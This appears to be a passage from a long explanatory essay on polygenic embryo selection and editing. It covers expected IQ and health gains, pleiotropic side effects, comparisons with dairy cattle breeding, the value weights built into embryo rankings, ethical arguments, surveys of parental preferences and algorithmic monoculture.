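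Even if IVG worked, each additional embryo would add less to the expected gain, because extreme scores are rare on a bell curve. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated the possible gains. They assumed that predictions for a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, which requires a score that explains half of all variance in IQ. The right-hand column repeats their calculation for a score that explains 19%.

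| Selection | Shulman and Bostrom's gain | Gain with a 19% score |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 points | 2.6 points |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 points | 7.1 points |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 points | 11.6 points |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 points | 15.0 points |
| Five generations of best of 10 | under 65 points | under 36 points |
| Ten generations of best of 10 | under 130 points | under 71 points |

With a 19% score, going from 10 embryos to 100 adds 4.5 points, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 3.4. The best of 1,000 embryos lies far out in the tail of the curve, which thins so quickly there that the best embryo is only a little better than the second best. Testing costs rise much faster than the gain. At Orchid's price of $2,500 per embryo, scoring 1,000 embryos would cost $2.5 million, so large batches would be affordable only if both testing and eggs were cheap.

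### Several generations in a dish

The last two rows of the table describe iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would score a batch of embryos and keep those with the highest scores. It would then take stem cells from the chosen embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, and cross these to make a new batch. Each cycle might take months rather than the decades of a human generation, and nobody would be born until the last cycle.

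Repeated selection avoids the problem with large batches. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos need only 50 embryos for a single line of descent, plus those for the lines it crosses with. Choosing the best of 100,000 in one step would require finding an extremely rare, favourable combination of the parents' alleles. With repeated selection, each crossing also combines favourable alleles collected in earlier rounds.

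Shulman and Bostrom listed the largest gains as "less than" a given figure because they expected diminishing returns. As favourable alleles become universal among the selected embryos, less variation remains to choose from. The scores would also become less accurate, because each new generation shuffles the chromosomes and separates some of the scored variants from the nearby variants that affect the trait. After several cycles, the laboratory might be selecting markers that no longer predict much, and it couldn't detect this because there would be no grown children to measure.

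The totals of 65 or 130 points are therefore arithmetic limits. They are also valid only if a score fitted to ordinary people still works for combinations of alleles that no living person has. A gain of 130 points would put a child almost nine standard deviations above average, and no dataset includes anyone close to that.

Couples might not want the result either. Repeatedly crossing close relatives is dangerous, so a laboratory would have to bring in embryos from other families. If every crossing used an unrelated line, the original couple's share of the embryo's DNA would fall to half after one crossing and a sixteenth after four. Most people who pay for IVF want a child who is genetically theirs. A government or a small group with unusual aims might care less about genetic relatedness, but it would still need human IVG first.

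### Editing many variants at once

Editing, unlike selection, could give an embryo alleles that neither parent carries. In *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025), Peter Visscher and colleagues modelled what would happen if a laboratory could change several disease-related variants in an embryo, and found that ten edits could cut the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10% to well under 1%. The reduction for major depression was much smaller, because each known variant has little effect on it.

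The threshold model explains how so few edits could reduce disease risk so much. Suppose each of ten edits lowers liability by 0.15 standard deviations (an invented figure), for a total of 1.5. A disease that affects 10% of people would then affect about 0.3% of those with the edits. Choosing the best of five embryos with Nucleus's diabetes score lowers liability by only about 0.4 standard deviations. Some protective alleles are also so rare that almost no couple carries one to select for, but editing could in principle give any embryo two copies.

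These calculations assume that researchers know which variants cause disease, that the effects of the edits add up, and that a laboratory can make every edit without damaging anything else. Visscher's team presented the work as speculative and expected such editing to become feasible within about three decades. In a commentary published with it, Henry Greely, Kevin Mitchell and Shai Carmi, who also worked on Lencz's study, called editing embryos to prevent disease unsafe and unproven. They doubted that researchers can reliably identify the causal variants and worried about the variants' other effects.

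For intelligence, the first assumption is the biggest obstacle. If a typical edit added 0.2 IQ points (again an invented figure), matching the 7 points from choosing among ten embryos would take 35 edits. If only half of the targeted variants were real causes, it would take 70. Selection avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing which variants are the causes. Even Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, who favours genetic enhancement, expects editing of many variants to be years away, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*.

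The most important recent experiment changed only two parts of the genome. In June 2026, Dieter Egli of Columbia University and his colleagues reported using base editing on human embryos not intended for pregnancy. Older CRISPR methods cut both strands of the DNA and rely on the cell to repair the break. A base editor nicks one strand and changes a single letter (The New York Times, 2026). The team targeted *PCSK9*, a gene that affects cholesterol, and *HBG*, which controls a form of haemoglobin that the body makes before birth. Changes to *HBG* might prevent sickle cell disease.

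Egli's team had tried the older method in 2020, on a mutation that causes blindness. The embryos repaired the cut properly only about half the time, and some lost long stretches of DNA or a whole chromosome. Reason reports that the new edits avoided this kind of damage. But many embryos became mosaics, with the edit in only some of their cells. Palmgren (2026), in *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely*, also lists unintended edits elsewhere in the genome among the remaining problems.

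Mosaicism would get much worse with many edits. If each of ten edits succeeded independently in 90% of cells, only about 35% of cells would have all ten. Testing the embryo might not reveal this, because the few cells in the biopsy may differ from the cells that become the child.

The Columbia preprint says that "translation to a clinical context remains premature", as the Center for Genetics and Society notes. Nathan Treff, a co-author of the preprint, was formerly at Genomic Prediction and is now chief clinical officer at Nucleus, so a company that sells embryo selection already has a link to editing research. In Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, outside scientists worried that the United States was becoming more willing to accept editing for enhancement.

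Other laboratories are adopting the method for different purposes. The University of Cambridge's *First use of precision editing to study human embryo development* (2026) describes researchers using base editing to learn what a gene does in early embryos. Origin Genomics, the startup that Stein profiled, wants to repair genes that cause disease. Neither project requires changing dozens of variants at once, although better tools for single edits would help anyone who later tried to do so.

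## Side effects on traits nobody selected

A couple who choose an embryo for its intelligence score also get the rest of its DNA. Most of that is random, and on average no better or worse than any other embryo's. But some variants in the score also affect other traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy, so choosing a high score will tend to shift those traits too.

The shift may be too small to notice in a single family. But if millions of couples favoured the same score, they would push the same unselected traits in the same direction without anyone intending to.

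### Why two traits go together

One variant may affect two traits separately, for example by changing a protein that does different jobs in the brain and the gut. Or it may affect one trait that then causes the other, as when a variant makes people heavier and the extra weight raises their risk of type 2 diabetes. *Assessing the evidence for shared genetic risks across psychiatric disorders and traits* describes a third case, in which two variants each affect a different trait but usually occur together. In all three cases, choosing an embryo for one trait tends to change the other.

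Two traits can also be correlated because of who has children with whom. *The Genetic Correlation between Height and IQ* examined 7,905 people in 2,936 families and found that more intelligent women tended to have taller partners (a correlation of 0.18), as did more intelligent men (0.11). Children of such couples get alleles for height from one parent and alleles for intelligence from the other. Tall people in the next generation would then be slightly more intelligent on average, even if no variant affected both traits. *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health* reports a similar pattern for mental health, with partners' conditions correlating at about 0.13 or 0.14 whether the conditions were the same or different.

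Correlations between traits that come from mating patterns or ancestry largely disappear among a couple's embryos, as they do among siblings. If mating patterns were the only link between height and intelligence, choosing the embryo predicted to grow tallest would not also raise expected intelligence.

The standard measure of overlap is the genetic correlation, which compares the effects of variants on two traits across the whole genome. If variant $j$ has effects $a_j$ and $b_j$ on the two traits, and the variants are independent and measured in standardised units, it is

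$$r_g = \frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2 \; \sum_j b_j^2}}$$

The genetic correlation between two traits runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0 doesn't rule out pleiotropy, because some shared variants may raise both traits while others raise one and lower the other.

Researchers usually estimate genetic correlations from unrelated people, so mating patterns and ancestry can distort them. Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025), in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, avoided this by including parents' DNA in the analysis, which isolates the effects of a person's own alleles. The last author is Alexander Young, the Herasight geneticist. They found that the usual method had overestimated the genetic overlap for 22 pairs of traits. For example, the correlation between education and body mass index shrank from −0.29 to −0.07, which is not distinguishable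 from zero. The correlations for many other pairs hardly changed.

### Calculating a side effect

The expected change in an unselected trait B is

$$\Delta B = \Delta S \times \delta_B$$

where $\Delta S$ is the shift in the selected score, in standard deviations, and $\delta_B$ is the difference in B that goes with one standard deviation of that score between siblings. Choosing the best of five embryos shifts the score by 1.16 × 0.71, or about 0.82 standard deviations. Choosing the best of ten shifts it by 1.09.

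*Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* (Liao, Keser and colleagues, 2025) compared British twins' genetic scores for 11 psychiatric conditions with their test results between the ages of 4 and 23. Between non-identical twins aged 16, an autism score one standard deviation higher went with general cognitive ability 0.096 standard deviations higher. If a couple chose the embryo with the lowest autism score out of five, the expected change in that score would be −0.82 standard deviations. The expected change in ability would then be −0.82 × 0.096, or −0.079 standard deviations, a loss of about 1.2 IQ points.

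The margin of error runs from about 0.3 to 2.1 points. The true figure is more likely to be in the lower part of that range, because this was one of the largest effects among many comparisons, and chance usually inflates the largest estimates. A positive link between the bipolar score and verbal reasoning at age 12 was no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for testing so many combinations.

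Their results for ADHD show why the rule needs a comparison between siblings. People with high ADHD scores did worse on cognitive tests, and by age 23 the effect was 0.129 standard deviations, larger than the effect for autism. But most of the association came from differences between families, so a couple who selected against ADHD in the hope of a more intelligent child would probably be disappointed.

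### Lowering one disease and raising another

Screening embryos for a single disease can raise the risk of another if the alleles that protect against the first also cause the second. Lencz and colleagues simulated this for a choice among five embryos, with scores that each explained 10% of the variance in liability. Negative genetic correlations between diseases are uncommon and typically about −0.1. At that correlation, selecting against one disease in the simulation raised the risk of the other by about 6%, if each disease affected 5% of people or fewer.

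For two diseases that each affect 1% of people, this means about five fewer cases of the first and 0.6 more of the second per 1,000 children chosen this way. The most negative correlation the team found in a large database was −0.3, between ulcerative colitis and chronic kidney disease. A correlation that strong would raise the risk of the second disease by 22% if it affects 1% of people. The benefit exceeded the harm in every scenario, though a couple might disagree if the second disease was much worse than the first.

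More often, the side effects of disease screening should be helpful. Capalbo and colleagues found that most genetic correlations between diseases are positive or close to zero. Type 2 diabetes and heart attacks share risk alleles, as do most pairs of psychiatric disorders, so selecting against one tends to reduce the risk of the other. The few exceptions they report mostly involve psychiatric disorders, such as an inverse correlation between schizophrenia and obesity.

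Genomic Prediction's health index relies on this overlap, according to *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction*. The company's test on sibling pairs is good evidence that using the index to lower the risk of one of its 11 diseases doesn't raise the risk of another, but it doesn't show how the index affects the risk of other diseases.

### Education scores and bipolar disorder

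The best-known warning about side effects concerns education. Patrick Turley and colleagues estimated in 2021 that choosing an embryo by its score for educational attainment would raise the child's risk of bipolar disorder from 1.0% to 1.16%, a relative increase of 16%, or about one extra case per 600 children. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* (Ogbunugafor and Edge, 2022) discusses this estimate.

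In the liability threshold model, such an increase requires a shift in liability of only about 0.06 standard deviations. But if every couple in a population selected this way for five generations, and liability rose by the same amount each generation, about 2% of people would develop the disorder instead of 1%.

The estimate may be too high, since Tan and colleagues found that education's correlations with other traits generally shrank when they isolated direct effects.

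A score for intelligence could even have the opposite effect. In UK Biobank data from 2016, *Shared genetic aetiology between cognitive functions and physical and mental health* found that bipolar disorder had a genetic correlation of +0.22 with education but −0.11 with performance on a short reasoning test. For schizophrenia, the figures were +0.13 and −0.30. Some of the alleles that keep people in education may therefore act on something other than reasoning ability, such as ambition, and these may be the ones that overlap with psychiatric risk. *Associations between common genetic variants and income* reports that the genetic influences on income that are not shared with education are associated with a lower risk of some of the psychiatric disorders that correlate positively with education.

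The details are not settled. *Splitting schizophrenia*, a 2026 study of about 380,000 UK Biobank participants, confirmed that people with higher bipolar scores had spent longer in education, but found no such association for schizophrenia. Still, it seems clear that similar-sounding scores can have different side effects. Evidence about education therefore can't establish whether an intelligence score is safe, and a test of one company's intelligence score may not apply to another's.

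### What Herasight tested

Herasight has published the most extensive test of a commercial intelligence score, *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*. It reports no substantial adverse pleiotropy. As with the accuracy results, all the authors work for the company. The conclusion rests on three comparisons:

| What Herasight measured | Who it compared | Main results for a higher score |
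|---|---|---|
| Nine life outcomes | Adult siblings in UK Biobank | More education and income, better self-rated health, less neuroticism, no clear difference in happiness |
| 19 diseases | Up to 17,661 sets of UK Biobank siblings | Lower estimated risk of all five cardiometabolic diseases, but clearly so only for high blood pressure |
| 20 psychological traits | Up to 5,940 American children aged 9 or 10, from different families | Fewer symptoms of ADHD and psychosis, better mood, no increase in autistic traits |

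The sibling comparison of life outcomes is the most reassuring because it detected an effect as small as 0.049 standard deviations, on neuroticism. A large harmful effect on any of the nine outcomes would probably have shown up. By the rule for side effects, choosing the best of ten embryos would lower neuroticism by about 0.05 standard deviations, far too little for the parents to notice.

The disease comparison is much less sensitive. A disease that affects 1% of people would supply about 350 cases in a sample of that size. With that few cases, by a rough calculation, the study would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Turley's team estimated for bipolar disorder. A harm or benefit of that size could therefore exist without appearing in Herasight's results.

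The psychological comparison included enough children to reliably detect effects of about 0.05 standard deviations. But it compared children from different families, so the apparent benefits may partly reflect their homes or their parents' choice of partners. The company acknowledges this and treats the results mainly as evidence of the direction of the effects. The children were also too young to have developed schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, which usually begin in early adulthood, or most cases of anorexia, which tends to begin in adolescence.

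Herasight also investigated why the associations exist. If the score affected other traits only by making children more intelligent, its association with each trait should be a fixed fraction of the association between measured intelligence and that trait. The results for the 20 traits fit this pattern closely, with a fraction of about 0.54. This is the expected result if intelligence itself leads to fewer ADHD symptoms, for instance, and it makes a large separate effect of the score on any of these traits less likely. It gives no information about traits Herasight did not include.

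Liao and colleagues found that alleles for autism went with higher ability, but Herasight found that alleles for ability went with slightly fewer autistic traits. Both could be right, because different alleles may be involved. The autism score comes from people with a diagnosis, whereas Herasight used ratings of ordinary children's social behaviour.

There is moderate evidence that choosing among a few embryos by this score does no great harm to health, and it may have some benefit. There is very little evidence on severe adult mental illness, and none on traits that biobanks rarely record, such as honesty or political attitudes.

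### Correcting side effects with an index

A couple who know about a side effect can select against it. They can rank embryos by a selection index, which is a weighted sum of several scores, and give the unwanted trait a negative weight.

How much this reduces the expected gain in intelligence depends on how well the second score predicts disease. Suppose, using invented figures, that selecting on an intelligence score raises liability to some disease by 0.05 standard deviations per unit, and that a separate disease score, uncorrelated with the first, predicts a difference in liability of 0.2 standard deviations per unit between siblings. Giving the disease score a quarter of the weight of the intelligence score cancels the side effect, since 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The expected gain from choosing among ten embryos would fall only from 7.1 IQ points to 6.9.

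If the disease score predicted a difference of only 0.05 per unit, it would need the same weight as the intelligence score, and the gain would fall to 5.0 points. When the score is weak, removing even a small side effect means giving up much of the gain. This was a problem in Turley's example, because the available scores for bipolar disorder were less accurate than those for education.

In both cases, someone had to know about the 0.05 first. An index can't offset an effect that no one has measured or include a trait that has no score. Adding more known traits doesn't solve this, and the new scores may have unknown side effects of their own. Even for known traits, statistics can't determine how much IQ a given reduction in disease risk is worth.

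### Pushing a score beyond its data

Choosing the best of ten embryos moves the score by about one standard deviation, well within the ordinary range among siblings. Repeated selection, over several generations or in a laboratory dish, could move it much further. tsvibt warns that selecting strongly enough for a score may raise the score without raising the trait, or may damage something else.

No biobank includes people with such extreme scores, and everyone in a biobank survived to adulthood. tsvibt notes that if some combination of alleles kills embryos, it will be missing from the data, and the score won't reflect that risk.

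Supporters of strong selection reply that the genetic change would be less extreme than it sounds. If a trait were influenced by 10,000 independent variants, each with an even chance of being the version that raises the trait, the average person would have 5,000 of these versions, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone seven standard deviations above average would have 5,350. People with 5,200 are born naturally, though rarely, and it would be odd if another 150 small changes suddenly caused a breakdown. If a whole population moved that far, the frequency of each favoured allele would rise only from 50% to 53.5%. Capalbo and colleagues argue similarly that even if everyone screened embryos against a disease influenced by 400 alleles, the average score would fall by less than 5% in a generation.

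The counting argument is a good reason to doubt that strong selection must produce a bizarre genome. But it doesn't rule out side effects from ordinary pleiotropy, because the unselected trait may be just as polygenic. If each unit of the score shifts another trait by 0.05 standard deviations, seven units will shift it by 0.35, however little each allele's frequency has changed.

Genetic variants that are harmless individually may together produce a trait the body can't cope with. tsvibt gives the example of Robert Wadlow, who grew to almost nine feet, had circulation problems and died at 22. His height came from a hormonal disorder rather than an unusual collection of ordinary variants, and the disorder itself may have caused some of the harm. But if his height caused the problems, someone who reached nine feet through thousands of harmless variants would have them too. Any fifty of those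 variants would be safe, because they would add only a few centimetres. Nobody knows whether intelligence has a similar limit, or where it would be.

### What happened to dairy cows

Farm animals are the best evidence of what sustained selection can do. Capalbo and colleagues note that breeding hens only for eggs and cows only for milk has damaged the animals' welfare.

American farmers bred dairy cows mainly for milk for much of the twentieth century. The average yield per cow more than doubled between 1960 and 2000 because of breeding and better feeding. Over the same period, Holsteins, the most common dairy breed, became harder to get pregnant. A high-yielding cow that has recently calved often uses more energy than she can eat, which makes it harder for her to conceive. Only about 4% of the variation in pregnancy rates is genetic, so fertility looked unpromising to breed for, and the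 main national breeding index gave it no direct weight.

In 1994, bulls began to score higher on the index if their daughters stayed longer in the herd. This helped fertility indirectly, because farmers tend to cull cows that fail to conceive. In 2003, the US Department of Agriculture added the daughters' pregnancy rate to the index. The genetic decline in fertility stopped around this time and later partly reversed, while milk yields continued to rise. Breeders corrected this serious side effect even though fertility is barely heritable, but only after decades of decline, and they needed pregnancy records from very large numbers of cows.

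American breeders began using official DNA-based rankings of bulls in 2009. The rankings let them choose a bull as a calf instead of waiting about five years to see how much milk his daughters gave. According to Ogbunugafor and Edge, genomic prediction roughly doubled the rate of improvement in milk yield.

It also sped up inbreeding. The usual measure is the effective population size $N_e$, the number of animals in an idealised, randomly mating herd that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one. Inbreeding rises by about $1/(2N_e)$ per generation. There are many millions of Holsteins, but tsvibt cites an effective size of under 100, which implies a rise of at least 0.5 percentage points per generation. That is at least 0.1 points a year if a generation takes five years, and 0.2 if it takes two and a half. Inbreeding in American Holsteins has risen faster per year since 2009 than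 before. An index that scores each animal separately tends to make this worse, because the top-ranked bulls are often close relatives.

Embryo selection should not cause inbreeding of this kind. A popular bull can father tens of thousands of daughters by artificial insemination, while most bulls father none. A couple choosing among their own embryos does not stop other couples from having children, so the number of parents stays the same. Inbreeding would become a risk only if many families used the same few high-scoring sperm or egg donors. Breeders also select far more intensely than couples can and, as Ogbunugafor and Edge point out, they control both mating and the animals' environment.

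The comparison with cattle understates one problem with embryo selection, though, because side effects would take much longer to detect in people. A heifer usually has her first calf at about two, so farmers soon learn whether a bull's daughters are fertile, and a central body can change the index for the whole industry. If an intelligence score slightly raised the risk of bipolar disorder, the first cases would appear about twenty years after the embryos were chosen. An effect on dementia would take seventy years or more to appear, and by then the selected children might have grandchildren.

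## The value judgements inside an embryo ranking

No dataset can show how much IQ a lower risk of disease is worth, so anyone who ranks embryos on both has to decide. A company that gives each embryo one overall score has made this decision for the couple, whereas couples who set the weights themselves at least know that they have made it.

### Decisions that come before the report

Researchers can build a useful score for a trait only if they have recorded it in very large numbers of people and DNA predicts it reasonably well. In *Polygenic Health Index, General Health, and Pleiotropy*, Widen, Lello and colleagues (2022) combined scores for 20 diseases into a health index. The team included people from Genomic Prediction, which sells an index of this kind. They call their choice of diseases "partly idiosyncratic", because it depended on which scores worked well, with priority for common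 diseases that shorten life.

Parents may care about something that the ranking doesn't include. In *My Family's Embryo Selection Process*, a mother who used Herasight writes that depression mattered a lot to her and her husband. Herasight offered no score for it by default because it is so hard to predict.

Somebody also has to define a good outcome. Widen and colleagues chose a longer life, and their index is

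$$I = \sum_d l_d(\rho_d - r_d)$$

where $l_d$ is the number of years of life expectancy that disease $d$ costs, $\rho_d$ is the average person's lifetime risk, and $r_d$ is the risk predicted from the DNA. Suppose a disease costs six years and the average risk is 20%. An embryo with a risk of 15% then gains 6 × 0.05, or 0.3 years.

This definition leaves out suffering that doesn't shorten life. Basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that is rarely fatal, is on the team's list but has no weight in the index. The disability-adjusted life year, a common alternative in public health, also counts years of living with an illness. The weight then becomes $l_d + q_d \Delta y_d$, where $\Delta y_d$ is the number of years between the typical onset and death, and $q_d$ rates how disabling the disease is from 0 to 1. If a disease shortens life by one year but people live with it for 35 years, a $q$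 of 0.2 raises its weight from 1 to 8, while a $q$ of 0.1 raises it only to 4.5. People who have the disease may disagree with people who don't about the right value of $q$.

*Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk* sets out the reasoning behind an "embryo health score" like Genomic Prediction's, arguing that doctors, counsellors and patients need a single ranking for practical reasons. Herasight's equivalent is a longevity index. When Astral Codex Ten's author tried it on a set of 20 embryos, the healthiest gained 1.66 years.

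A single score can hide which diseases account for most of the gain. When Widen and colleagues picked the person with the best index from random groups of five, the chosen people had about 31% less Alzheimer's disease and 12% less depression. But depression contributed about four times as much as Alzheimer's to the total gain, because it was far more common in the test group and had 1.6 times the weight. The mother who used Herasight might not have accepted that balance, because all her aunts and uncles have dementia and Alzheimer's is the disease she finds most distressing.

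Companies also decide which traits to display and advertise. Fechtel's critical essay *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (2026) notes that Nucleus's posters in the New York subway read "Have a smarter baby" and "Have a taller baby", while Orchid's marketing promises a first step towards "healthy kids". Few couples have a view on left-handedness before they see a number for it in a report.

### How two sets of weights reverse a ranking

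Suppose a couple has two embryos with these invented predictions:

| | Embryo 1 | Embryo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IQ, relative to the couple's average embryo | +4 | −1 |
| Lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes | 24% | 16% |
| Lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease | 12% | 9% |
| Total with the mother's weights | −24 | −28 |
| Total with the father's weights | −44 | −35 |

The mother adds 3 for each IQ point and subtracts 1 for each percentage point of diabetes or Alzheimer's risk. The father adds 1 for each IQ point, and subtracts 1 for each percentage point of diabetes risk and 2 for each percentage point of Alzheimer's risk. She ranks embryo 1 first and he ranks embryo 2 first, although they agree on every prediction. If her weight for IQ were below 2.2, she would also rank embryo 2 first. So would a pure health index, because it gives IQ no weight.

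If the couple average their weights, embryo 2 ranks first. If the mother had written 30, 10 and 10 instead of 3, 1 and 1, her trade-offs would be the same, but the average would put embryo 1 first because her larger numbers would outweigh his. The real couple avoided this by scaling each partner's weights to the same total before averaging them.

They had eight embryos and about twenty traits. Where their weights differed greatly, they argued, and often one of them changed their mind after learning something about a disease. In other cases the disagreement was about values, and they left their weights different. Their top embryo had the lowest risk of diabetes, a middling risk of schizophrenia and only the third-highest predicted IQ.

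### Arguments about choosing a child's traits

The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that couples should select the child, of those they could have, who is expected to have the best life. He named this principle procreative beneficence, and Anomaly and Johnson discuss it in *The Ethics of Genetic Enhancement*. It assumes that some lives go better than others for the people who live them, that information about an embryo helps to predict how well its life will go, and that parents therefore have a reason to use that information. The principle doesn't depend on any child being harmed. A couple who pick embryo 1 haven't made embryo 2's child worse off, because that child will never exist. They haven't made embryo 1's child worse off either, even if embryo 2 would have been healthier, because picking embryo 2 would have produced a different child.

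The best objection to procreative beneficence is that there is no agreed scale for comparing lives. The couple in the example can't use the principle to choose an embryo, because they disagree about what makes a life go well. Jonathan Anomaly, who defends the principle, admits much of this in *Creating Future People* (2024). He writes that creativity may come at the expense of conscientiousness, and that nobody can be sure which traits will help a child in a fast-changing world. He replies that parents need only do their best with what they know. That works as general advice, but the principle still can't produce a ranking until someone decides how much weight to give each trait.

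Supporters sometimes answer critics with Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's "reversal test". Someone who thinks it would be bad to raise intelligence should ask whether it would be good to lower it. If both seem bad, they should explain why the present level is the best one. This is a fair challenge to parents who deliberately pick the embryo with an average score, but a weaker one to parents who refuse to look at the score, because they are leaving the trait to chance rather than aiming for a particular level.

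The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to parents choosing their children's genetic traits. In *The Future of Human Nature*, which appeared in English in 2003, he argued that free people must be able to see themselves as shaping their own lives and as the equals of those around them. Children can challenge their upbringing and later reject it, but they can't do the same with a genome that their parents chose for a purpose. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would agree.

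One reply is that children never choose their genes, whether or not their parents select an embryo. Selection is also a weak way to impose a plan on someone. A child whose parents chose an embryo for seven extra expected IQ points could still become a plumber or a monk. Habermas could answer that he objects to another person's intention, however small its effect. What the parents expect of the child afterwards would then matter a great deal. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, warns that children may disappoint such expectations, and that parents may come to treat them as objects. The mother who used Herasight, whose son is too young to have an opinion, writes that she and her husband had forgotten all the scores until she decided to write about them.

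Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, was more worried about the parents. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he argued that children are gifts, and that parents who try to control what they are given lose some of their humility and their ability to love a child whose traits they did not choose. He also feared a loss of solidarity, because the successful might feel less obligation to the unlucky if people came to see talent as something parents had arranged. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, an American conservative think tank, similarly warns in *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* that screening would turn parents into consumers of a made-to-order product.

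Parents can choose an embryo and still accept the child unconditionally. Sandel's position is consistent, since he accepted medical treatment and criticised pushy parenting as well as genetic selection. But he objects mainly to a controlling attitude, and a couple who screen once for schizophrenia may have less of it than a couple who hire a tutor for their two-year-old. Whether selection makes parents more controlling is partly an empirical question, and no child chosen this way has grown up yet.

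Disability scholars criticise the weights. On the social model of disability, much of the harm comes from surroundings that don't suit disabled people, such as a building without a ramp. The right value of $q$ for blindness would then depend on the city a person lives in, and making the city more accessible might be better than selecting against blindness. A related "expressivist" objection is that selecting against a disability expresses a low opinion of people who have it.

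Anomaly and Johnson reply that the expressivist objection works only if a disability is part of someone's identity, which they consider doubtful. This reply is weak when applied to Deaf people who share a language and a community. A stronger reply is that a woman can take folic acid to prevent spina bifida without thinking less of anyone who has it. The comparison is imperfect because folic acid protects one child's health, whereas selection replaces one possible child with another. It also doesn't address the social model of disability.

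Anomaly adds a distinction from economics between all-purpose and positional goods. An all-purpose good, such as a healthy heart, helps its owner however many other people have one. The value of a positional good depends on how many others have it and how much they have. Height is partly positional, since not everyone can be taller than average. If all parents selected for it, they would spend a lot of money and leave their children's relative heights much as before.

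In *Creating Future People*, Anomaly includes intelligence, empathy and self-control among the traits that help people whatever their goals. He also works at Herasight, which sells an intelligence score. Longevity Investors' *Jonathan Anomaly* lists him as the company's Director of Scientific Research and Communications, and the podcast *Selecting the Superman?* introduces him as a co-founder.

One trait can be both kinds of good. Intelligence helps someone understand a contract, regardless of anyone else's IQ, but it also helps them win a university place that someone else then loses. Even an all-purpose good can be worth less when everyone has the same version. Anomaly himself imagines a genetic enhancement that protects each child against tuberculosis, although the population would be safer with more varied immune systems.

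### Do parents want the same things?

The second premise of the lock-in argument is that many parents' choices favour the same contested ideals. The most direct recent evidence on this is the survey behind the earlier 61% figure. Edmond Awad of the University of Exeter led the study, with Savulescu as senior author, and it appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. A University of Oxford press release, *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*, gives the main results.

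The team asked 735 Americans whether they would test embryos for each of four attributes. They showed another 732 Americans pairs of embryos and asked them to choose.

| | Would test for it | Drop in the chance of choosing an embryo with a raised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

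People were less keen to test for low IQ than for heart disease, but once they had the information, they avoided low IQ almost as strongly. A parallel study of 623 adults in China found the same pattern, with slightly larger gaps. So a company that adds a trait to its standard report may change which embryos people choose, even if few customers would have asked for that trait.

The results support the idea that parents would agree on avoiding low intelligence and antisocial behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence that parents would agree on raising a child's expected IQ from 105 to 112. The choices were hypothetical, and the team thinks people may have been unusually willing to test because they were asked about avoiding low IQ, while earlier surveys asked about selecting for high IQ. An average can also hide disagreement. If a third of people always rejected the embryo with a raised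 risk of low IQ and everyone else ignored that risk, the gap would be about 33 percentage points, almost exactly what the team found.

Other surveys show more division. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* reports that 78% of Americans approved of selecting embryos to avoid physical disease, but only 36% approved of selecting for behavioural traits and 30% for physical traits such as height. Capalbo and colleagues describe a survey of 6,823 Americans who imagined they were already having IVF and that screening was free and safe. Only 38% said they would probably use it to select for educational attainment. In *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, participants were more willing to select against microcephaly, in which a baby's head is unusually small, than against deafness or a low-normal IQ.

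Even two people who buy an intelligence score can value it very differently. For the mother who used Herasight, IQ made up 13% of the possible variation in an embryo's total score, compared with 5% for her husband.

Selecting on many traits reduces the pressure on any one of them. If a couple choose the best of ten embryos by an index of 20 unrelated traits, including IQ, all with equal influence, the expected gain in IQ is 7.1/√20, or about 1.6 points, instead of the 7.1 expected from selecting on IQ alone.

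Average IQ can rise even if most parents don't select for it. If every couple had ten embryos, and a third of couples selected only on IQ while the rest ignored it, the average gain would be about 2.4 points. Almost nobody would offset this by selecting for lower IQ, because hardly any parents want a less intelligent child.

Preferences may also spread. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that people were modestly more willing to use a service after being told that most people who could use it did. Anomaly expects a "preference cascade" to make embryo selection normal, and his employer needs that to happen.

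### When many parents rely on the same few scores

Parents who want different things for their children could end up choosing embryos in the same way. One couple may want a quick-witted child, another a child who loves mathematics, and a third a child who will earn a good salary. If the only relevant score on the embryo report comes largely from a 13-question reasoning test in UK Biobank, all three couples may use it to choose.

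Computer scientists study a similar problem called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate for each member alone. For example, if two firms hire from the same pool using separate rankings, the second may spot a good candidate whom the first overlooked. A shared ranking would lead both firms to overlook the same candidates.

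Monoculture can also arise when different algorithms learn from the same data. Collecting data is expensive, and *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that American health-care algorithms draw disproportionately on a few large hospitals in three states. Similarly, in embryo scoring, Herasight and Nucleus both depend heavily on UK Biobank to predict intelligence, and Widen and colleagues trained most of their 20 disease scores on it.

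In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems that share data are more likely to fail the same people. They divided the rate at which all the systems failed the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people independently, both will fail the same person 1% of the time. If the observed rate is 3%, the ratio is 3.

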